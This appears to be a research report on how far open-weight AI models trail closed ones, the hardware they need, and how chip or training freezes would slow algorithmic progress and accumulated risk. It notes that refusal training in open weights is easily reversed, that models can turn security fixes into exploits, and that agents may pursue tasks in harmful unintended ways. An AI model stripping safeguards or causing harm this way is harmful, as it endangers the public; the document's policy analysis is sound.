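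Other safeguards are part of the weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Mistral reports that Large 4, as published, refuses 96.6% of them on average across three tests. AISI warns that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. In its own tests of recent open-weight models, the safeguards were barely an obstacle.

Safeguards vary even before anyone tampers with them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models. But it appeared harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

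A developer can instead try to prevent the model from ever learning the dangerous material, which leaves nothing to unlock. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological threats from the training data and training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they tried to restore the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after the initial training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

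It is unclear how well this would work for the strongest open models, which have over a hundred times as many parameters and are trained on much more data. Anyone with the weights can also keep training a model for as long as they choose, so resistance up to a given number of steps makes a capability harder to restore but does not rule it out.

Moonshot tried something similar in 2026 with a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cybersecurity data from its training. The released version still solves 81% of the problems in a difficult hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without this restriction. These are Moonshot's own figures, and they don't show how easily someone could close the gap by training the model further. Finding flaws in software probably draws on much of the same knowledge as writing it, so a developer can't completely remove one ability while keeping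 the other. This approach may work better for biological weapons, because a model can be useful to most customers without knowing much about them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The strongest models are usually closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. If an open-weight model of similar ability appears a few months later, no one can withdraw the capability anymore.

Epoch AI measured this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, and the score difference averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The test was lenient, because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at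 least 5% of recalculations from resampled data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

Epoch gives two reasons why even this may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for the public ones. And closed developers do not always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead.

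AISI looked only at cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks on their own. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results. The results also don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber capability that AISI saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

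A later result suggests that the lag in cybersecurity may not be shrinking steadily. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The two institutes use different tests, so the difference between their estimates is not evidence that the lag grew. A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

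How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the day the lag is measured. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the researcher Sebastian Raschka compared each major open model with the first closed model to reach the same score on a fixed index. Most were two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind, while Ergo was 175. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, but 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached its score. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so release-day figures understate the usual lag.

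The lag is longer when measured by human judgements. On Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers from different models, Claude Opus 4.6 still ranked above every Chinese model in late November 2026, more than nine months after its release, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). These votes may depend more on style than on ability, but they suggest that an open model can match a closed one on benchmarks before users like it as much.

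A constant lag in months can hide a widening gap in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If the task length that closed models can handle doubles every D months, then

closed task length ÷ open task length = 2^(lag ÷ D)

Mozilla puts D at 5.5 months, so closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If D fell to four months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 2.1.

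### Whether a capability in a closed model is bound to spread

One could argue from these measurements that a capability is bound to spread once a closed model has shown it, because someone will publish an open model with the same capability within a few months. If that were right, withdrawing or restricting a closed model could only delay access to the capability.

The lag reflects a period when developers continued to train and publish open models, so whether the capability would still spread after a halt depends on what stops. Training continues in a chip freeze, and open developers could well catch up on the chips they already have. In a training freeze, nobody could train a new open model to match the closed one, so the capability could reach the public only if someone stole or published the closed weights, or adapted an existing open model well enough to match them.

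Further training can greatly improve an existing model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all of the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Whether a training freeze would stop such a project depends on how much additional training it allows.

Open developers will probably keep catching up with closed ones as long as training continues. They can use distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers, and they can read published research. Even when a closed developer publishes nothing about its methods, competitors can see from its results what is possible.

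Training a model to a similar level also takes less computation over time. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored almost as high on Epoch's index (148 against 150). Epoch estimates that training it took less than a tenth of the computation used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. New companies can also start developing models. Amazon says it built the infrastructure behind Ergo from scratch in 11 months, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*.

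Developers and governments can also lengthen the lag. They can restrict access to a stronger model's answers, which distillation requires; only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5 after July. Better security makes it harder to steal weights or unpublished methods. Some companies that publish open models keep others closed. Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through the developer's service. Developers of open models can also hold back a particular ability, as Moonshot did with hacking, so a dangerous capability may spread more slowly than the average lag suggests.

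Licensing could have a larger effect if governments required a licence to publish weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. Amazon's customers worried about new rules on American companies' use of Chinese models, but such rules would not stop Chinese developers from publishing weights or people elsewhere from downloading them. Rules that apply only to closed models could help open models catch up sooner, if reviews delay closed models while open developers continue at the same speed. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of leading models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

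Restraint works only if every developer that could publish the model holds back. Suppose five companies could each publish a model with some dangerous capability, and each has a 20% chance of doing so in a given year (these figures are invented). If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten companies it is 89%. In reality, the companies watch one another and may face the same regulator, so their decisions are not independent. But the calculation shows why caution at one or two of them would not lengthen the lag much.

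If training continues and nobody restrains publication, a capability in today's best closed models will probably diffuse to an open model within about a year, and often within six months. This forecast is less reliable for capabilities that developers deliberately withhold and for sudden jumps such as those of April 2026. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare, for example by finding and fixing flaws before attackers have comparable tools.

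### What hardware the strongest open models need

Downloading a model is much easier than running it. The strongest open models have a trillion parameters or more, and all the parameters have to fit in the chips' memory for the model to run at a reasonable speed. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Amazon offers Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, in three versions that store the parameters at different levels of precision. The table shows the size of each download divided by the memory of an H100.

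| Version of Ergo | Download size | H100s needed just to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 bits per parameter | 626 GB | 8 |
| About 8 bits per parameter | 1.17 TB | 15 |
| 16 bits per parameter | 2.22 TB | 28 |

These are minimum figures, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. A typical server has eight H100s with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Loading the smallest version leaves only 14 gigabytes for everything else, so a user with H100s would probably want two servers even for that version. Epoch estimates that an H100 costs $22,000 to $35,000, so the 16 chips would cost about $350,000 to $560,000. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be enough.

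Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger, with about 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored as compactly as the smallest version of Ergo, it would take up about 1.6 terabytes and need at least 20 H100s. GLM-5.3, with about 700 billion, would need five or six.

Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters per token and Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion. This reduces computation but not the memory required, since the next token may use a different part of the network. Once the weights are loaded, the same chips can serve many requests at once.

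A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could afford one such installation. Running a thousand of them would take 16,000 H100s, which few organisations have. Amazon can also run Ergo on hardware that most people who download it cannot get. On Amazon's cloud service, the model produces over 400 tokens a second, and about 2,200 with a specialised new chip.

People who cannot afford the hardware can pay a cloud company to run an open model for them. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at one of its simulated network attacks would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open models, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The cloud company can cut these customers off, much as Anthropic cut off the users of Fable 5. But the customers can move to a competitor that offers the same model, or rent chips and run it themselves.

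Most downloads of open models are of models much smaller than those at the frontier. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for only 1%. The total number of open-weight downloads therefore greatly overstates how many people hold a model close to the frontier.

But small models are improving too. Epoch found in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that continues, a capability that now requires two servers will be available on a home computer in about a year, and a shortage of data-centre chips will no longer prevent individuals from using it. A training freeze would slow this progress, because most of it comes from training better small models, but people could still compress the large models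 they already have.

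## How much further existing chips and models could be pushed

A model can usually do more than it did at release, because people keep finding better ways to adapt and use it. Installed chips could also train better models than they have so far, as researchers find methods that need less computation. So C₀, the highest capability people could get from existing chips and models, is probably above that of today's best model, by an amount that depends on the kind of freeze.

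### Improving finished models under a training freeze

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways to improve a model after its initial training. Some techniques teach the model to use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Others change the instructions it receives, have several copies work on parts of a task, generate many answers and pick the best, or fine-tune the model on better data.

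Researchers had tested these techniques on different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues compared them by estimating how many times as much training computation would have produced the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain. Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small model fine-tuned to use five tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so Toolformer's gain on those tests is more than 20.

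| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of original training) | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| An agent that plans, acts and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |

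Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. But the gains are narrower than those from more training. InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900 at that task but none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers, so they had little confidence in any single one. They also could not say how much the techniques would achieve together.

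Developers have already built many of these gains into their models, so a freeze that began now would not bring all of them again. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which developers train to think for longer before they answer, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in initial training computation. The leading models already have that gain, and it is unknown how many techniques of similar value remain. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast posted on an online forum, points to signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the underlying model already had. If so, the gains available under a training freeze would run out once people had brought out most of those abilities.

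People could also spend more computation on running existing models (inference). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of more inference with that of a better model. Its figures imply that using ten times as much inference increases research work about as much as switching to a model 8 to 15 points higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. The comparison is rough, since it combines two older studies of different tasks. It also concerns only the amount of work done, and running ten times as many copies of a model may not help with a problem that no copy can solve.

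How much existing models could improve under a training freeze depends on what the freeze counts as a new training run rather than an adaptation. If it allowed adaptations that used up to 1% of a model's original training computation, most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed would remain legal. Fine-tuning on a large set of carefully cleaned scientific text would not, because they estimated that it takes about 10%. Further training like that used to make Z.ai's GLM-5.3 might or might not be allowed.

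A full freeze would also stop research on new techniques. People could still apply known techniques to models that lack them and use more compute on each answer, so C₀ would rise for a while and then level off.

### How fast algorithms improve

During a chip freeze, developers can keep training new models, and algorithmic progress lets them get more from each run. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

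Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves vary widely. For the initial training of language models, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3 times a year and another of 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. For the whole process, including fine-tuning and reasoning training, they cite estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year. Compounded over five years, progress at 1.5 times a year would make training about 8 times as efficient, compared with 243 times at 3 times a year and 100,000 times at 10 times a year.

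The estimate of 3.5 comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured progress by a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, and attributed part of its growth to larger training runs and the rest to better algorithms. Their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so their result is compatible with nearly all of the other estimates. Developers have also published little about how much computation they have used since 2024, which makes the recent rate especially hard to estimate.

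### Whether the gains depend on growing compute

All of these rates come from a period when training runs were growing quickly. If algorithms improved only because the runs grew, a chip freeze would stop both the growth and the improvement.

Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more computation it then needed. An earlier analysis had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. The improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold at small scale, and adding others from the literature still left the total below 100-fold.

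They then trained models of different sizes and found that one improvement, the switch from LSTMs (an older kind of network) to the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), became more valuable as the models grew. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the typical training budget of a notable model in 2023 gives a gain of about 350 times. Including a better division of computation between model size and data, and the improvements that work equally well at any scale, brings the total gain to 3,360 times. About 88% of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) depends on the size of the training run.

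This implies that some of the apparent progress from new ideas came from one old idea, the Transformer, whose benefit grew as companies bought more chips. In a chip freeze, developers would keep that benefit at today's scale, but it would stop growing. They might also overlook new methods whose benefits appear only in training runs too large for their existing chips.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 estimate, examined the same possibility and found its effect negligible. It fitted equations to the published results of hundreds of models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments. Experiments are better at isolating a cause, but the largest model in these had only 29 million parameters, and the result for 2023 extrapolates a trend to far larger training runs. The experiments also cover only advances made before reasoning models, so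 they don't show whether recent progress depends on scale to the same degree.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) examines how much capability rises when the training budget stays fixed, which is the relevant question for a chip freeze. If algorithmic progress does not depend on scale, developers with large and small budgets gain equally. If it does, those with the largest budgets gain most, and a freeze at today's level would leave the leading developers with more room to improve than the small-scale experiments suggest.

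### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments, and the experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt by Whitfill and Wu (2025) to estimate how well one can replace the other was inconclusive. A formula that economists often use shows why this matters so much:

research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

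Research effort here depends on labour and computing, which both start at 1. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other, and if it is negative, a shortage of either limits research effort. Suppose a chip freeze keeps computing at 1 while labour grows without limit, perhaps because AI systems do the work of researchers. Research effort then levels off at 5.7 times its original value if ρ is −0.4, 32 times if ρ is −0.2, and about 100 times if ρ is −0.15, but it grows without limit if ρ is zero.

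The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), uses a median of −0.15. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a 2026 note from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses zero.

One argument that neither computing nor researchers are a hard limit is that companies still pay high prices for both, even though computing per researcher has grown enormously over the past decade. If either were a hard limit, more of the other would by now be almost worthless. The usual reply is that total computing is the wrong measure. Researchers learn most from experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and because those runs have grown about as fast as the total supply of computing, the number of such experiments has hardly changed.

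That reply weakens the case that AI labour alone will speed up research. It also weakens the case that a chip freeze would slow research down, because if the chip supply and frontier training runs both stopped growing, researchers could still run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

### Two ways to calculate effective compute

To estimate how much a freeze slows progress, forecasters combine training computation and algorithms into effective compute. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an early model of this kind. Its best guess was that AI able to perform every cognitive task would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to perform 20% of them. Most later models calculate effective compute as a product:

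E = C × S

Here C is all the training computation spent so far, S is the efficiency of today's algorithms and E is effective compute. (C is an amount of computation, unlike the capability C₀.) The alternative is a running total:

dE/dt = T × S

T is the rate at which a developer uses computation for training, with each unit weighted by the efficiency of the methods in use at the time.

The running total and the product give similar answers while training grows fast, because most of the computation is then recent. They differ if training freezes. T drops to zero, so the running total stops rising, but the product keeps growing because E rises as long as researchers publish better algorithms. The running total is closer to the truth, since a new algorithm doesn't change the weights of models already trained. It is slightly too strict, because fine-tuning with little compute can bring some of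 the benefit to an old model.

The gap is also large when training continues on fewer chips. As an invented example, suppose that training computation and algorithmic efficiency have each been tripling every year, and that a developer then loses nine tenths of its chips while efficiency continues to triple. The table shows effective compute as a multiple of its level at the time of the cut.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
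|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 9 | 81 | 729 |
| Tenfold cut, product | 3.3 | 11 | 36 |
| Tenfold cut, running total | 1.4 | 2.6 | 6.2 |

The developer would have reached 9 in a year without the cut, but with it takes about 1.8 years according to the product and 3.4 according to the running total. Forecasters can also misuse the product in the opposite direction by cutting C itself to a tenth. Effective compute then falls tenfold immediately, as though the developer had lost its best model along with the chips.

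### Five years of a chip freeze

In a chip freeze T stops growing but doesn't fall to zero. The outcome then depends on how quickly researchers run out of easy improvements. The usual assumption is

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^b

where b measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. If b is zero, the same effort always produces the same growth. METR's simpler model puts b between 0.3 and 1.

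The next table applies the running total to a freeze that begins when training computation and efficiency have both been tripling every year. It assumes that research effort stays constant and no chips fail. The last column converts effective compute into points on Epoch's index, using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training computation.

| After five years | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Points gained |
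|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 243 times | 59,000 times | 71 |
| Chip freeze, b = 0 | 243 times | 485 times | 40 |
| Chip freeze, b = 0.3 | 26 times | 104 times | 30 |
| Chip freeze, b = 1 | 6.5 times | 42 times | 24 |

Under these assumptions, a chip freeze still allows between a third and just over half of the progress expected without one. Even in the lowest row, the gain is three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Anyone claiming that today's chips could never produce anything much more capable than today's models would have to argue that algorithmic progress will almost stop.

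The calculation could be too generous because it treats all training as one endless run. Developers sometimes restart with a new design, and the total then has to build up from zero on a fixed supply of chips. The true efficiency gains would also be smaller if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale. On the other hand, the table leaves out any help from AI with the research and any increase in the number of researchers.

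It also leaves out the computation that developers could move from experiments to training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while the other 90% went into experiments. A developer with a similar split could stop all its experiments and train with ten times as much computation on the same chips, which would be worth about 15 points. It would probably do this only once, because it would be giving up most of its means of finding better algorithms.

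### How much a cut would slow progress

The running total gives a formula for the effect of losing chips, whether through attrition or because someone removes them. Suppose a developer's computing falls by a factor of k and then stays constant. Let N be the factor by which its progress slows, compared with a developer that kept all its chips but added none.

When each developer reaches the same effective compute, E, the growth rate of E is T × S ÷ E. At that point, the developer that suffered the cut has a T smaller by a factor of k and a growth rate smaller by a factor of N. Its algorithms (S) must therefore be better by a factor of k ÷ N to have reached the same E with fewer chips.

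Those better algorithms are harder to improve further. If research effort falls by a factor of k^a when computing falls by a factor of k, then the growth rate of S falls by k^a for lack of experiments and by a further (k ÷ N)^b because the remaining improvements are harder. With computing constant, effective compute eventually grows at the same rate as S, so

N = k^a × (k ÷ N)^b

Solving for N gives

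N = k^((a + b) ÷ (1 + b))

If b is very large, so that algorithms barely improve, N approaches k and a tenfold cut makes progress ten times slower. If b is zero, N equals k^a and only the loss of experiments matters.

In the AI Futures Model, ten times as much computing for experiments produces about 2.5 times as much research effort, an estimate based on interviews and surveys of researchers. This makes a about 0.4. A tenfold cut in computing then slows progress by a factor of 3.5 if b is 0.3, 5 if b is 1, and 6 if b is about 1.7. Simulations with a version of the model that uses the running total give a median slowdown of about 6 for the same cut, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The median is closer to 5 if the cut comes two years before AI can automate coding. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of algorithmic progress.

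METR's simpler model has its own values for a and b, so it provides a partial check. Putting the ends of its ranges into the formula gives a slowdown of between 4.3 and 8.7, and the midpoints give about 6.5. METR describes those values as educated guesses drawn partly from other models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The sixfold slowdown is relative to a world where the chip supply has already stopped growing. A step that would take one year with that fixed supply would take about six years with a tenth of it. The delay would be even longer compared with a world where companies keep installing chips.

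In a strict freeze, the cut would happen gradually as chips failed. With a mean service life of five years, the stock would take about eight years to fall to a fifth. A leading developer that increased its share of existing capacity fivefold, as OpenAI and Anthropic together could in principle, would still have as many chips after those eight years as it started with. Attrition would therefore slow the world as a whole well before it slowed the richest developers.

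### Forecasts with slower growth in computing

The AI Futures Model predicts when AI will reach several milestones, including an automated coder that could replace all the programmers in a leading AI project, and superintelligence, which would be far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The model extrapolates METR's data on time horizons and adjusts for growth in computing and staff, and for the help AI gives its own developers.

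One set of runs, using the settings that one of the model's developers prefers, shows what happens if computing power for training and experiments stops growing.

| Growth in computing | Automated coder | From there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

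Stopping in 2027 delays the automated coder by nine years, while stopping in 2029 delays it by about one. Two more years of building add a great deal of computing power, and by 2029 little further progress is needed. The date of a halt also mattered in the climate studies.

The long delay has two causes. In the model's near-term forecast, computing power for experiments roughly triples each year and human staff doubles, and about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from computing. If computing stops growing, algorithmic progress slows gradually towards 30% of its normal rate, averaging about half over the following dozen years. Training runs also stop growing, which roughly halves progress again, so three years of ordinary progress take about twelve.

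The simpler calculation above gives a similar range. Without a freeze, effective compute grows 729-fold in three years. With a chip freeze, the same growth takes about 9.5 years if b is 0.3 and about 24 years if b is 1.

The exact dates are less reliable than the ratios between them. An earlier version of the AI Futures Model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. The prediction moved to 2032 after its developers revised how they model the automation of research. With one developer's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder, which he then moved to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and data shortages. METR found that changing one assumption, whether time horizons grow faster as they lengthen, could move the predicted date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

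Whitfill and colleagues looked at slower growth instead of a halt. They used OpenAI's projections, in which spending on computing starts to grow more slowly around 2028, to forecast when AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a month. AI would do this with 50% reliability in 2029 if the past trend continued, but not until 2033 with the slower growth. For 80% reliability, the delay is about seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because most of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed.

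Whitfill and colleagues assume that only computing for experiments limits algorithmic progress. Time horizons then grow in proportion to computing, so halving the growth of computing halves the growth of time horizons. The assumption rules out a software-only explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster on a fixed supply of chips. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. When they also counted human researchers, halving the growth of computing slowed the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%.

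By the same reasoning, if computing stopped growing, the growth of time horizons would eventually slow by about 90%, so a doubling that has taken seven months would take nearly six years. This slowdown is more severe than the one in the AI Futures Model, chiefly because this estimate leaves out AI researchers.

To support the theory, Whitfill and colleagues checked how time horizons rose with training computation within two model families whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, the relationship was close to the straight line they predicted, but it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

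*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic about progress without a breakthrough. It predicts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Progress comparable to that of the six years after ChatGPT might then take another 20 to 25 years. METR's simpler model also assumes that growth in computing slows after 2029, to about 2 times a year at first and later to 1.25, but it still predicts that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research and development around 2032. In that model AI does an increasing share of the research, while *Slowdown After 2028* assumes that current methods run out of easy gains. Both could be right about the effect of fewer chips and still give different dates, because they make different assumptions about how close AI already is to doing research on its own.

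### Whether AI could speed up its own progress on fixed chips

The estimates above would all be too low if AI systems could improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and work out when it would happen.

If algorithms become 1% more efficient, capability rises by about 0.065 points on Epoch's index, using the same conversion as before. More capable AI makes research more productive, but further improvements are harder to find. Historically, research effort has had to rise by about 1% for every 1% gain in efficiency to keep progress at the same rate. For more capable AI to offset this, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, since 0.065 × 15% is about 1%.

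Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to only about 0.6% more research, and progress slows unless people add chips or researchers. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising recently. The technical workers METR surveyed thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Both figures are self-reported, and people may not be good judges of how much faster they work.

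Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers a later stage, when AI can do all the research involved in improving AI software. It gives about a 60% chance that progress then accelerates, at least at first. This is compatible with the findings of Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate how strong the feedback is today. Forethought also guesses that algorithms could become between a million and 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) times more efficient before they reach their limits, but calls that range hugely uncertain.

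Acceleration might also be brief. In one scenario that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI improves some parts of the training process but not others, so the slow parts soon determine the overall speed. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the software that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. AI systems that do research also need chips, and in a freeze, every chip that runs one is unavailable for experiments, training or paying customers.

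Because AI could accelerate AI research, the start date of a chip freeze matters even more. A freeze that begins while AI gives researchers modest help would probably slow progress a great deal, but if it begins after AI has automated most of the research, existing chips might still allow very large gains. In the AI Futures Model, simulations of what happens once AI has automated the research range from superintelligence within months to progress that stalls until someone adds more compute.

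### When less well-funded groups could reach the same capability

Better algorithms also let more people reach a capability that only the leaders have today, often called the access effect. Suppose a developer can afford 1/m of the training computation that the leader used, and algorithms become r times more efficient each year. With the budget unchanged, the smaller developer can match the leader's present model after

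delay = ln m ÷ ln r years

| Algorithmic progress per year | Delay with 1% of the leader's budget | Delay with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 17 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 3 years |

A chip freeze does not stop this process as long as the research continues. Even if the leading developers' progress nearly stopped, universities, smaller companies and eventually criminal groups could match what they had already achieved.

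The delay for the smallest groups may be closer to the top row. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that developers of very small models gained only about 20-fold from a decade of algorithmic progress, less than the 32-fold they attribute to ten years of better hardware. Large developers gained thousands-fold. If much future progress also depends on scale, it will widen access more slowly than the leaders' results suggest. A chip freeze would also end the hardware gains and probably make chips more expensive, which would affect groups with little money first.

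Few groups need to train a model from scratch, because they can adapt an open-weight one. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that a much wider range of people could afford post-training enhancements than could afford the original training. The computation to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. An enhancement at 1% of that would cost $500,000, and one at 0.01% would cost $5,000. Someone might therefore give an open-weight model a dangerous ability that its developer never found in testing. A training freeze that still allowed fine-tuning would do little to prevent this, because the weights and many of the techniques are already public.

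## How a stock of AI systems turns into risk over time

A data centre full of idle chips harms nobody, and neither do weights that nobody runs. For an existing model to do harm, someone has to run it. Then a person, or an AI agent pursuing its task in a way nobody intended, has to attempt something harmful, and the defences have to fail. Roughly,

harmful events per year = number of users or agents × attempts by each per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

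The stock of chips and models affects how often AI causes harm but doesn't determine it. More chips let more copies run, and a more capable model is more likely to succeed. But the number of people who try to commit fraud with AI also depends on their chances of getting caught, and their success also depends on how carefully banks check payments. For a rare, catastrophic event, the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds is the hazard rate.

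### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from a change and doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes. The article suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a transition risk.

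That description fits building the first superhuman system better than it fits existing models. Existing models mostly create state risk, because every year that criminals can download a model that helps with hacking, one of them might use it. A full freeze would prevent the transition for as long as it lasted, but the state risk would continue. People who expect most of the danger to come from the transition will therefore think little risk is committed, even if they agree with others about what today's models can do.

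The standard formula for accumulated state risk appears in an economic model of technology and human survival by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance that the harm occurs at least once within T years is

P = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over the period. The exponential is needed because a first catastrophe can happen only once. When the total hazard is small, the probability is almost equal to it. For example, a total of 0.04 gives a probability of 3.9%.

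If the period also includes a transition with probability p of catastrophe, people have to survive both, so

P = 1 − (1 − p) × exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

If the transition risk is 10% and the total state hazard is 0.04 (both numbers are invented), the combined risk is 13.5%. Each further transition would add another factor of the same kind.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine the two kinds differently. They multiply a term for the level of technology by a term for how fast it advances, so the hazard drops to zero when progress stops. This is convenient for studying growth but unsuitable for committed risk, because it assumes that nothing already built is dangerous. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress that further development can also reduce risk if any risky technology already exists.

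### Whether standing still is dangerous

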